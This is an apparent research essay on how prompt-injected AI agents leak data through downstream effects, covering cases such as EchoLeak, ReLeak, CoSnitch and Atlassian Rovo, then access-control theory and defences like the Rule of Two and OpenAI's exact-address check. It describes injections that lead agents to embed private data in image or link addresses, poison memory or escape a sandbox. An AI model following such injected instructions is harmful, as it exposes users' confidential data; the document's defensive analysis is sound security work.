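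The designers of a permission system could have predicted the leak only if they knew what the background software did. Microsoft could have known, because it ran both Copilot and the file storage. But companies usually divide such products among different teams, and each team's decision can look reasonable on its own. The people who let Copilot save files to the user's own storage could assume that storage was private, while those who wrote the background software could assume that employees had created the files and meant the links to be there.

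The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox where the agent can run Python code to analyse data or draw charts. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. The researchers broke that isolation, and the agent's code sent confidential data directly to an outside server.

This was not strictly a downstream effect, because the data left while the tool call was still running. But it shows that judging actions by their effects can fail when the judgment relies on wrong information about the software. A designer who accepted Microsoft's promise could have reasoned correctly that code in a sealed sandbox cannot send data anywhere, and approved every run, even though the sandbox was not sealed.

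Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6, up from an initial 7.4, and fixed it first, on 17 September. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, dates the document fix to 11 November and the image fix to 15 November. Based on when Cato sent its reports, Microsoft took at most 50 days to fix the sandbox flaw and at least 83 days to fix each of the other two. Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

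Antipov reports that Cato's researchers directed other AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next round of tests. Attackers can presumably do the same, which makes it riskier to rely on a route being too obscure to find. The code interpreter is also available to agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools, although nobody has confirmed that the sandbox flaw affected them.

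Faisal reports that the researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The record partly supports them. Microsoft fixed each flaw it learned about, but Copilot still could not reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Since 2025 it had also gained the ability to create files and run code. These features are useful to customers, but each gave the researchers another way to get data out.

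CoSnitch, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that Varonis disclosed in August 2026, caused harm through Copilot's saved memory. Many assistants save short notes about a user, such as her job or how she likes her reports, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the attack used malicious links and "persistent memory poisoning", which means planting false or harmful notes in that memory. The researchers discovered the flaw by repeatedly asking Copilot questions about itself. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) lists automatic execution of the attacker's instructions and data theft among the flaw's effects and gives it a severity score of 8.8.

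Here the stated target of the save was the user's own Copilot memory, and the later step was Copilot's use of that memory in new sessions. Microsoft controlled both. In ReLeak, the document already contained the confidential information when Copilot saved it, so a thorough inspection might have found that information. A planted memory need not contain anything confidential, but it can influence later conversations about documents that do not exist yet. When the memory is saved, a permission system therefore cannot list the data it might expose or the people who might receive that data.

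A more practical test for the permission system is where the memory came from, which it can check only if the software has kept a record. A preference the user stated herself is very different from one that came from a stranger's link, even if the wording is identical.

Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its servers, but a fix that blocks new attacks does not necessarily undo old ones. Notes planted in memory remain until someone deletes them, and so do the copied instructions in the Word documents that Constantin described. A full repair therefore includes finding anything an attack stored.

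### What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets out the stated target in each case and the step that exposed the data.

| Case | Stated target | Step that exposed the data | Who controlled that step | Made public | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The user reading Copilot's answer | The browser loaded an image | Microsoft's page, in the user's browser | June 2025 | In place by June 2025 |
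| Link previews | The user's own chat | The chat service fetched a link | The messaging company | 2024 | Developers can turn off previews for their own posts |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's upload service | The service filed the upload under the attacker's key | Anthropic | January 2026 | None at publication |
| SearchLeak | The user reading a search answer | Bing fetched an outside address | Microsoft | June 2026 | In place by June 2026 |
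| CoSnitch | The user's Copilot memory | Later sessions used planted notes | Microsoft | August 2026 | In place by August 2026 |
| SalesBleed | Salesforce's own interface | A domain name lookup | Name servers, the last one the attacker's | September 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | The user reading Copilot's answer | Bing fetched an outside address | Microsoft | December 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
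| ReLeak, documents | The user's or company's file storage | Background software requested a link | Microsoft | December 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | An isolated sandbox | Code contacted an outside server | Microsoft's sandbox, running the agent's code | December 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

The stated target did not reveal the outsider in any of these cases, but the permission system sometimes had other evidence. The Claude Cowork command included the wrong key, and the ReLeak document contained an address on an unfamiliar server. The system could have found both before the action ran. No inspection of a tool call could have revealed the sandbox failure.

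They also differ in who could have closed the route. In most of the Copilot cases, Microsoft ran the software that exposed the data, so it could change that software without changing the agent's permissions. A small company that builds an agent to post in Slack can't change Slack. It has to find out how Slack handles links and keep checking, because Slack can change its software at any time.

As with the earlier flaws Willison described, the vendors mostly blocked specific routes by which data could leave. Salesforce, for example, responded to SalesBleed by repairing its control on links, which protects only against known routes. Zenity's researchers warned that other companies' agents are vulnerable to the same kind of attack if they meet conditions similar to Willison's three.

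All of these cases came from security researchers, and none has a confirmed victim, though the evidence for this is stronger in some cases than in others. Microsoft said no attacker had taken user data through EchoLeak, and the record for SearchLeak lists no exploitation. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, or real attacks using it, when it published, but it cannot see everything that happens on Microsoft's servers. Nobody appears to have reported real attacks that used the Claude Cowork, SalesBleed or CoSnitch flaws.

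The absence of known victims is reassuring only if victims would have noticed the attack. Someone whose data left through Bing or a background process would have found nothing unusual in her sent mail, and her employer's network logs might have shown only traffic to Microsoft. The companies that ran those services had the best chance of detecting an attack, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than an outside researcher's could be. A researcher's demonstration proves only that an attack can work under the conditions of the test, so these cases show which routes exist but not how often criminals use them.

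## What access-control research says about data after release

The weakness behind the Copilot and Salesforce attacks is about as old as shared computers. Access control determines who may read, change or run something. By the early 1970s, researchers knew fairly well how to keep one program from opening another's files, but they knew much less about how to control what a program did with data it was allowed to read.

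### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A company that uses an outside firm's tax program, for example, can deny it access to everything except the company's accounts, but the program has to read those, and the firm may have written it to pass them on. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign, whereas one that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results.

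Lampson listed ways the data could get out and sorted them into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's use, which its owner has to see and which can have other information encoded in it.
- Covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can read the data from the changes in speed.

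The agent incidents mostly used modern counterparts of files and bills. The document that Copilot saved in ReLeak was a storage channel, and the image address in EchoLeak worked much like the bill.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical. An agent that could not contact any other software would be little more than a chatbot. Lampson instead proposed a rule he called transitivity: if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help its caller leak it, a standard Bing did not meet in SearchLeak.

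Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested that the customer determine what the program puts into the bill and the covert channels. The equivalent for an agent might be a message template with no room for a web address. Where closing a channel is impractical, the customer can instead limit how much data it carries.

### The confused deputy

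Lampson's program leaks because its owner designed it to. Copilot's developers didn't intend it to leak, and their case is closer to one that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). That incident happened about eleven years before the paper, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file where the compiler would put debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user should not have been able to write to that file, but the compiler had permission to, so it overwrote the records.

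Hardy could not fault the code that produced the debugging information, which had been correct when it was written. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and banning all writes to its directory would have blocked people with good reasons to write there. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare but no way to specify which one to use for a given operation. Security researchers now call this kind of permission ambient authority because it applies automatically to whatever the program does, no matter who requested it.

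An agent has ambient authority if it can use all its user's permissions to carry out any instruction it reads. In the Copilot Cowork test, whoever wrote the malicious skill had no access to the user's files, but Cowork did, and it used that access to follow the skill's instructions. In one respect the problem is worse for an agent than for the compiler, because a language model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following, while the compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging.

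Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and Tymshare would give it one for the statistics file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. Similarly, an agent might get access to last month's invoices instead of the whole mailbox, so a prompt injection could expose much less.

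However, capabilities do not control what happens to data once a program has it. The pre-authenticated links in the Copilot Cowork attack were much like capabilities, since anyone holding one could download the file. In the Claude Cowork attack, the injection supplied a valid key to the attacker's account, so the agent had proper authority to upload files there. To stop that theft, the permission system needed a rule about which data could go to which account.

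### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, provided a general form for such rules. She observed that most access controls governed immediate access to a file without considering where its contents could go next. Her model gives a security class to every object that can hold information, which may be a file, a program variable or a user. It has two further parts:

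- The flow relation, written →. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B.
- The combining rule, written ⊕. Anything computed from information in classes A and B belongs to the class A ⊕ B, called their join.

Information flows from one object to another whenever it affects the other's value. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids. Before a program puts a value computed from objects *a*₁ to *a*ₙ into object *b*, it therefore has to satisfy this condition:

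class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*)

Denning showed that the classes should form a lattice. The set of classes is finite, and the lowest class can flow into all the others. Every class can flow into itself, and no two different classes can each flow into the other. If A can flow into B and B can flow into C, then A can flow into C. The join of two classes is the lowest class that both can flow into.

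These conditions keep the rules consistent. If the rules allow data to move from a private file to a shared folder, and from the folder to the web, then banning a direct transfer from the file to the web achieves nothing.

One of Denning's examples builds classes from sets, and the same pattern works if two users, Ana and Ben, share an assistant. Each class is a set of names, and information in that class may contain private data from only those people. Information may flow from one class to another only if the second includes every name in the first. The join of two classes contains every name in either.

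| Class | Example | Classes it may flow into |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no names) | A list of public holidays | All four |
| {Ana} | Ana's calendar | {Ana} and {Ana, Ben} |
| {Ben} | Ben's calendar | {Ben} and {Ana, Ben} |
| {Ana, Ben} | A free hour found by comparing both calendars | {Ana, Ben} only |

If the assistant compares the calendars and finds that both people are free on Tuesday at three, that result belongs to the class {Ana} ⊕ {Ben}, which is {Ana, Ben}. Ana's class is {Ana}, so the assistant may not tell her the time. This is inconvenient but consistent, because knowing the time would reveal something to her about Ben's calendar.

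Denning's model also covers information that reaches several places at once. The information must be able to flow into the greatest lower bound of those places' classes, which is the highest class that can flow into all of them. In this example, that class contains only the names that all the recipients' classes share.

Suppose the assistant sends Ana a chat message with an image whose address contains text from her email. If the system considers only the apparent recipient, Ana, the message is allowed to contain her private data. But if the chat program will send the image address to an unknown server, the recipients' classes are {Ana} and ∅. These have no names in common, so the message can include only public information. This is a precise way to judge a message by its actual recipients, but somebody still has to specify that the chat program loads images.

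Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure. A permission system would not have to check the whole chain in advance if every program in it kept the labels and checked its own step. The chat programs, search services and name servers in the agent incidents evidently did not do this for the agent's data. A cautious designer could treat a program that ignores labels as belonging to the least private class it might send data to.

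Information can also flow without anyone copying it. Suppose Ana's assistant declines meetings only when she has a medical appointment. An organiser who knows this can tell from the assistant's reply whether she has one. Denning called this an implicit flow. A filter that searched the assistant's replies for text from Ana's calendar would miss it.

Even the record of blocked actions can reveal a secret. Denning warned that a program could deliberately attempt forbidden operations in a pattern that depended on confidential data, so that the program's owner could read the data from the log. This was one reason she favoured checking programs before they ran. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a check, simple enough to build into most compilers, that can prove a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential inputs. An agent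 usually chooses its steps as it goes, so there is no complete program to check in advance, and systems that label an agent's data generally have to do so while it runs.

### Noninterference and declassification

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started from what an outsider can see. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the other group sees. To state this exactly, let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let *w*₋G be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*:

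output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after *w*₋G

In PromptArmor's test, G would be Cowork and *u* would be the attacker reading the server's log. Without Cowork's Teams message, the log would not have contained the links to the user's files, so Cowork interfered with what the attacker saw. Under this definition, only an action's effects matter, regardless of the message's recipient or how many programs relayed the data.

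SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits noninterference with giving a formal basis to military multilevel security, in which people may read only documents at or below their clearance level. But proving noninterference for an agent would require a model of all the software that handles its output. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their model did not describe ways users might get information outside the system.

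They also criticised methods that trace every potential flow of information to its end, because people then have to analyse many flows that can never occur. This is a fair warning about Denning's approach, since a permission system that blocked every conceivable flow would raise many false alarms.

Full noninterference is too strict for most practical purposes. A password check violates it, because a person whose guess is rejected learns that the guess was wrong. Publishing a company's average salary also violates it, because the average depends on what each employee earns. Practical systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate and authorised loosening of the restrictions on a piece of data. In *A Logical Account of Secure Declassification*, Banerjee and Naumann (2006) call declassification vital for practical use but still find noninterference attractive as a baseline.

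Ana and Ben could declassify the free hour so that the assistant can tell them both. But a mechanism that safely releases one fact may be unsafe if people can use it repeatedly. If Ana could ask about every hour of the year, she could work out much of Ben's calendar. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification* (2009), identify the main security concern as whether an attacker can use the release mechanism to extract more information than its designers intended. They classify approaches partly by what information is released, who releases it and where in the system the release happens.

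For agents, it especially matters who authorises the release. The user can decide to send her accountant an invoice, but a stranger cannot make that decision for her by writing instructions in an email. Nor does software declassify data by loading an image. Since a model may mistake the stranger's words for the user's, a permission system should not accept the model's account of what the user wants as sufficient authority.

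### Can a system predict every leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether someone about to grant access could find out what further access might eventually result. They represented permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the row's user or program has to the column's resource. Commands can add or delete rights and create or remove rows and columns, provided certain rights are already present. For example, one command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. A right leaks if a command can put it in a cell that did not contain it before.

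Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every access-matrix system, whether a given right can ever leak. Their proof builds an access matrix that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. The rows represent squares on the machine's tape, and the rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right can leak could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

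The question is decidable for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation, although Harrison and colleagues conceded that such systems are not very realistic. It is also decidable if no command can create new users or resources, but the answer may take impractically long to compute. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the original paper, one of them in the proof about single-operation systems. They supplied a corrected proof, and the main undecidability result stands.

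The theorem covers rights to resources, not the information in them. If an agent copies a secret into a public file, nobody gains a new right to the original, so checking rights to the original would not reveal the leak.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agents in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They reason that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation, so predicting whether it will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. In their example, an agent is told to simulate a program and take a forbidden action only if the program finishes. A checker that could correctly classify every agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They conclude that "this undecidability renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

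The proof rules out a perfect checker for idealised agents, but a permission system can still estimate the chance that a message will expose data, just as insurers estimate the risk of fire without knowing which houses will burn. Real agents also have limited memory and time, which makes it possible in principle to decide whether a message will expose data, although Harrison and colleagues pointed out that such limits do not make this easy.

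A permission system also does not have to predict everything an agent will do. In the imagined case, it can block the forbidden action when the agent proposes it, whether or not the simulated program would ever finish. Shi and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that a harmless-looking step may prepare for a harmful one. But if the harmful step also needs permission, the system can block it then. Their objection is stronger for downstream effects, such as the link request in ReLeak, because the software that causes them does not go through the agent's permission system first.

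Even then, a cautious approximation is possible. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to checking programming-language grammars for ambiguity. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but a standard test can prove that many useful grammars are unambiguous. A grammar that fails the test may still be unambiguous. Similarly, a permission system could approve only the messages it can prove safe and refer the rest to a person.

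A checker that works on any system, always gives an answer and never approves a harmful action must sometimes block harmless ones. A checker that blocks everything meets this standard but is useless. Harrison and colleagues thought it would be very hard to find a test for access systems as useful as the one for grammars. Denning, who knew of their result, looked for restrictions that would make security easy to decide, and chose the lattice.

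Shi and colleagues' own proposal also depends on estimating risk in advance. Before each action, the system would divide a score for its trust in the agent's information and intentions by a score for the damage the action could do. It would allow the action if the ratio was high, ask a person if it was marginal and block it if it was low. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that fixed permissions are not enough. For example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

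### Originator control

Downstream effects become harder to predict each time somebody passes data on. Originator control addresses this by giving the data's source a say in who gets it afterwards. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) defines it as a policy under which recipients need the originator's approval to redistribute a document or anything new that includes it. The policy began as a marking on paper documents under a directive from the US Director of Central Intelligence.

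In ordinary file sharing, someone who receives a document can often make a copy and decide who may read the copy. Under originator control, the originator's restrictions also apply to copies and derived documents, and only the originator can change them. Traditional systems enforce this through a central authority that checks each new reader against the originator's list. This works only where the authority has control, such as within one organisation's network.

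To extend control further, Park and Sandhu proposed distributing encrypted documents that recipients could open only in special software that checked for a licence. The originator could issue licences directly or authorise others to do so. The scheme depends on the software remaining trustworthy on a computer whose owner may want to defeat it, which Park and Sandhu admitted was difficult.

Applying originator control therefore requires knowing who each new recipient is and whether the originator has approved that person, directly or through someone else. Outside a central system, it also requires knowing whether the recipient's software will enforce the restrictions. An email address helps only to identify the recipient.

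By contrast, the pre-authenticated links in the Copilot Cowork attack gave access to anyone who had them. If each reader had needed a licence, the attacker might have obtained only encrypted data. But this protection would fail if the agent could issue licences on the user's behalf, because a prompt injection could cause it to issue one to the attacker.

The policy would also burden ordinary office work. In the invoice example, each supplier is the originator of its own invoice, so the user would need every supplier's approval before sending a summary to her accountant. That may be reasonable for intelligence reports, but few businesses would tolerate it for routine email.

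Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* later broadened the approach by adding obligations, along with checks that continue while someone uses the data. Continuing checks would help with colleagues who gain access to a shared calendar later.

### Risk-adaptive access control

Strict rules can also lead people to work around them. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, wrote that rigid controls in national security organisations kept information from people who needed it. Organisations responded with ad hoc exceptions whose total risk was hard to account for. The researchers, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, proposed replacing the usual yes-or-no decision with an estimate of the likely damage:

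risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

The value comes from the document's classification, with each higher level typically representing a loss about ten times as large. The probability combines *P*₁, the chance that the reader gives in to the temptation to leak the information, with *P*₂, which covers accidental disclosure beyond what the organisation is willing to accept:

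*P* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂

For example, if *P*₁ is 0.1 and *P*₂ is 0.2, then *P* is 0.28. If disclosure would cost $1,000,000, the risk is $280,000.

To find *P*₁, the system first calculates an index of temptation from the reader's clearance *s* and the document's sensitivity *o*:

temptation = *a*^(*o* − *s*) / (*m* − *o*)

Here *a* is a number greater than 1, and *m* is a level of sensitivity at which Cheng and colleagues thought a machine should no longer make the decision. Temptation rises with the document's sensitivity and falls as the reader's clearance rises, but it never reaches zero, because they assumed nobody is completely trustworthy. An S-shaped curve then converts this temptation index to a probability. In traditional multilevel security, the probability is in effect either 0 or 1.

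The system allows access if the risk is below a "soft boundary" and denies it if the risk is above a "hard boundary". If the risk is between the two, the system allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a charge against the reader's personal risk budget. An organisation can move the boundaries as its needs change.

Cheng and colleagues accepted that the probabilities were guesses, but argued that every access decision is a guess about the future and that a score at least makes the guess explicit. Their method starts by ranking accesses by how likely they are to lead to misuse, which does not require predicting anyone's behaviour perfectly.

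Fuzzy MLS calculates a risk score from a recipient's clearance and how much the recipient needs each category of information. Employers can determine both for their staff, but an unknown web server has no clearance or job, so a cautious system would give it the lowest rating on both. The score also depends on identifying the right recipient. In the Copilot Cowork attack, a score based on the user would have been low because she was entitled to her own files.

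Fuzzy MLS is also a weaker precedent for agents than it may appear, because it scored only people's requests to read information. In IBM's system, ordinary programs had to follow strict lattice rules that prevented them from moving information to a lower class, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to guard against faulty or malicious programs that might mislabel data. An agent is a program, and an injection can make it act maliciously, so the same caution seems to apply. Some newer permission systems nevertheless use language models to score an agent's actions.

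*Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users can do damage before the system acts to limit it, and that calculating the risk scores may be slow. Auditing may deter an employee who fears losing her job, but it is unlikely to deter a stranger with an anonymous server. A risk budget could help more by limiting the total exposure from many actions that each look minor, provided the system counts everyone the agent's actions reach.

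## Rules about tools, destinations and content

A fixed rule applies a set decision whenever a tool call meets a condition, such as using a particular tool or an outside address. No one has to estimate a risk. Other fixed rules apply after the call, such as a mail program's rule on whether to load an image.

### One self-addressed email, check by check

Suppose a prompt injection has misled the invoice agent. The agent gets a pre-authenticated link to a supplier's file, as Copilot Cowork did in PromptArmor's test. It then emails the user a summary containing an image hosted on a stranger's server, and puts the link in the image's address. The table illustrates five rules that could apply, in order, and does not describe any one product.

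| When | Rule | Information the rule uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the link | Give no download links for files on protected sites | The file's location | Refuses the link if the site is protected |
| The agent proposes the email | Ask before using any tool that sends messages | The tool's name | Asks the user |
| The agent proposes the email | Do not ask about messages to the user herself | The recipient's address | Cancels the request for approval |
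| Just before sending | Remove images on unfamiliar servers | The text of the message | Removes the image |
| The user opens the email | Load images only from listed sites | The image's server | Blocks the image unless its server is on the list |

Whether the exemption for the user's own address is safe depends on what it switches off. If it cancels only the approval prompt, the next rule still removes the image, and the user gets her summary without an interruption. But designers often have the system stop at the first rule that returns a definite answer. If the system stops at the exemption, no rule checks the text before the message is sent, and only the mail program can still prevent the leak. In PromptArmor's test, no later check removed the images or stopped Teams from loading them.

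### Labels on tools

A rule about tools needs to know what each tool does. In the Model Context Protocol, the programs that supply tools to agents are called servers, and since March 2025 a server has been able to attach annotations to its tools. Four of these describe behaviour:

- Read-only: the tool does not change anything.
- Destructive: its changes may delete or overwrite something, not just add to it.
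- Idempotent: an agent can safely repeat the call with the same arguments.
- Open-world: the tool deals with outside parties, not a closed set of data.

By default, an application should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and contacts outsiders. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), applications most often use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, an application might run a read-only tool without asking but warn the user about a destructive one.

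The read-only label is a poor guide to whether a tool can leak data, since a supplier could honestly apply it to a tool that fetches web pages, and requests for those pages can carry data out. The open-world label is more relevant, but its meaning varies. One server may apply it to tools that reach beyond the company's network, and another to tools that reach beyond the user's computer. The server attaches the label to the tool and not to each call, so an email tool would presumably have the same label whether a message was plain text or contained a remote image.

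The labels may also be false. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, since a malicious server could label a tool read-only and then use it to delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a flag it could not trust. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to rely on their labels. In practice, most applications trust the labels of any server the user has chosen to install.

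Even an accurate label describes only one tool, but the risk depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool for searching email cannot send data anywhere by itself, but an agent can combine it with one that can. Model Context Protocol therefore suggests using annotations in rules that cover a whole session, such as blocking open-world tools once the agent has accessed private data. It recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. A working group is also considering annotations on tool results and annotations that a server could set while a tool runs, which might distinguish one message from another.

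Turning off a tool can work better than labelling it. GitHub offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users enable. In the GitHub theft that Willison described, the stolen code left through a pull request, so a mode that prevented the agent from opening one would have closed that route.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a fixed rule to the agent's whole session. It builds on Willison's three conditions and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

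- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, so a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Because [C] includes changing things, the rule covers deleted files and unwanted purchases as well as data theft.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its designers could restrict it to messages from trusted senders, which removes [A]. They could run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes [B]. Or they could limit [C] by letting it send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

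The trusted-recipients option has the same weakness as Copilot Cowork's exemption. The user seems like the most trustworthy recipient of their own data, so a designer could let the agent email the user and believe that it no longer communicated externally. If those emails can contain remote images, the agent still has all three properties. The designer has to apply [C] to everything the email causes.

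Meta's travel assistant example comes closer to this. The assistant may visit web addresses that trusted sources have returned, but not ones it has constructed itself. Applying the same restriction to images in outgoing email would have removed the image from the invoice summary.

An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. It might start by browsing the web with no access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the agent may already have read a prompt injection on the web. Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and an agent that satisfies the rule can still make mistakes or give the user false information that an attacker planted.

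### Lists of permitted sites

In May 2023, Microsoft stopped its Bing Chat assistant from loading images in general by using a content security policy, a kind of allow-list enforced by the browser, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, whose author had reported the problem. SearchLeak later got around this kind of allow-list. The browser applies the policy when an image request would send data out, so nobody has to predict whether a message will cause such a request. The policy works the same way whatever the model has read or been persuaded to write.

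Its limitation is that a list of sites only controls which server gets the request next. The data can still reach an outsider if a permitted site does any of the following:

- It fetches addresses for other people, as Bing did in SearchLeak.
- It redirects visitors elsewhere, as OpenAI notes many legitimate sites do.
- It hosts other people's accounts. In the Claude Cowork attack, the agent uploaded files to Anthropic, as the list allowed, but into the attacker's account.

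These are ordinary functions of large services, the ones companies are most likely to put on a list. A company could shorten the list or permit only certain functions of each site, but then somebody has to learn what every permitted service does and notice when it changes. A short list also blocks many sites people have good reason to use.

An agent may still be able to reach the web when a setting appears to block it. Atlassian's Rovo is an agent that works across the company's office products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a guide containing a hidden injection and asked Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to an address on the attacker's website and opened that address without asking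 for approval. When the user reopened the chat, she saw only the suggested changes to her tickets.

The attack worked even after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with the tool for opening search results, which could also open an address Rovo had written itself. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that turning off web search stopped Rovo from contacting outside sites. The setting disabled only one feature, but any request to an outside server carried the risk. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed remote images in its answers, so removing the tool would still have left another route for such requests.

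PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaws on 23 May 2026 and published them more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) had found no update to PromptArmor's report by 8 August. A fix on 8 July closed a separate flaw, in which a victim who clicked a link to Rovo could lose data through an image request. It is unclear from either public account whether that fix also affected the attack through uploaded files.

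### OpenAI's check on exact addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI described a rule for links that avoids judging sites by their reputation. When ChatGPT or one of its agents is about to open an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is already public. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
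2. Before the agent loads a page or image, the system looks for the complete address in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it without asking.
4. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from her conversation.

The rule depends on where an address came from, so a famous domain makes no difference. An address that the agent has just composed from the user's invoices will almost certainly be missing from the crawler's record, because the crawler has never had access to those invoices. To leak data through a trusted site that forwards requests, the agent would normally have to put the data in the address it sends to that site, which would make the complete address new. The check would probably have caught Rovo's request too, because the agent had added the user's tickets to the address.

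Sometimes a new address reveals nothing the user would mind sharing. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a link to a car search service reveals that the user lives in London. She may be happy to share that to find a nearby car, but the system cannot tell this from the address, so it may ask her. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then requests confirmation for every link to those sites, including harmless ones.

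OpenAI says that its safeguard, Safe Url, either shows the user the information that a link would send or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way. A user who sees the information can at least judge whether to send it. OpenAI says these interventions are rare, which should limit approval fatigue. The safeguard also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research agent, as well as bookmarks in Atlas and searches in Deep Research.

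OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address the agent fetches. The check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that it contains no harmful instructions or that the site won't try to deceive the user. The agent can load a public page containing a prompt injection without a warning because the page's address is in the record.

Embrace The Red calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information can still leak, a limit that OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges. The blog also raises the concern that a developer who doesn't know about the safeguard may build a feature without it. This happened with an earlier version, which was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

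The check covers addresses that the agent is about to open. In the invoice example, the mail program, which has no connection to OpenAI's record, opens the image address. To prevent that leak, the permission system would have to look up every address in an outgoing message before sending it. This stricter rule would raise more false alarms because ordinary business messages often contain links to private documents and meetings.

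### Rules that remove an effect

Despite the failures of allow-lists, some fixed rules do prevent the downstream effect, whatever the action looks like. One example is a setting that stops a mail program from loading remote images. Similarly, if link previews are turned off in a chat program, the user would normally have to click a link before any data left. That setting matters for agents people use through chat, such as OpenClaw, which PromptArmor found was exposed to this kind of leak by default on Telegram.

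These rules also take little compute, because they don't need a second model to read each message. They are predictable, so a tester who runs the same case twice should get the same result. An auditor can read the rule and see why the system blocked a message. An attacker can't get past a rule with a persuasive argument, but he can look for an action it doesn't cover.

SharePoint's download restriction shows both the benefit and the drawback of such rules. PromptArmor recommends that organisations using Copilot Cowork block downloads from sites that hold sensitive files. According to its guide, Copilot can still use the files' contents to answer questions, but it can't obtain download links. Without those links, the messages in PromptArmor's attack would have given the attacker nothing to download.

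The restriction applies to employees as well as agents. Microsoft's documentation lists what they lose:

- They can open the files only in a browser.
- They cannot download, print or sync them.
- They cannot open them in other apps, including Word and Excel.
- They cannot move them to another SharePoint site.

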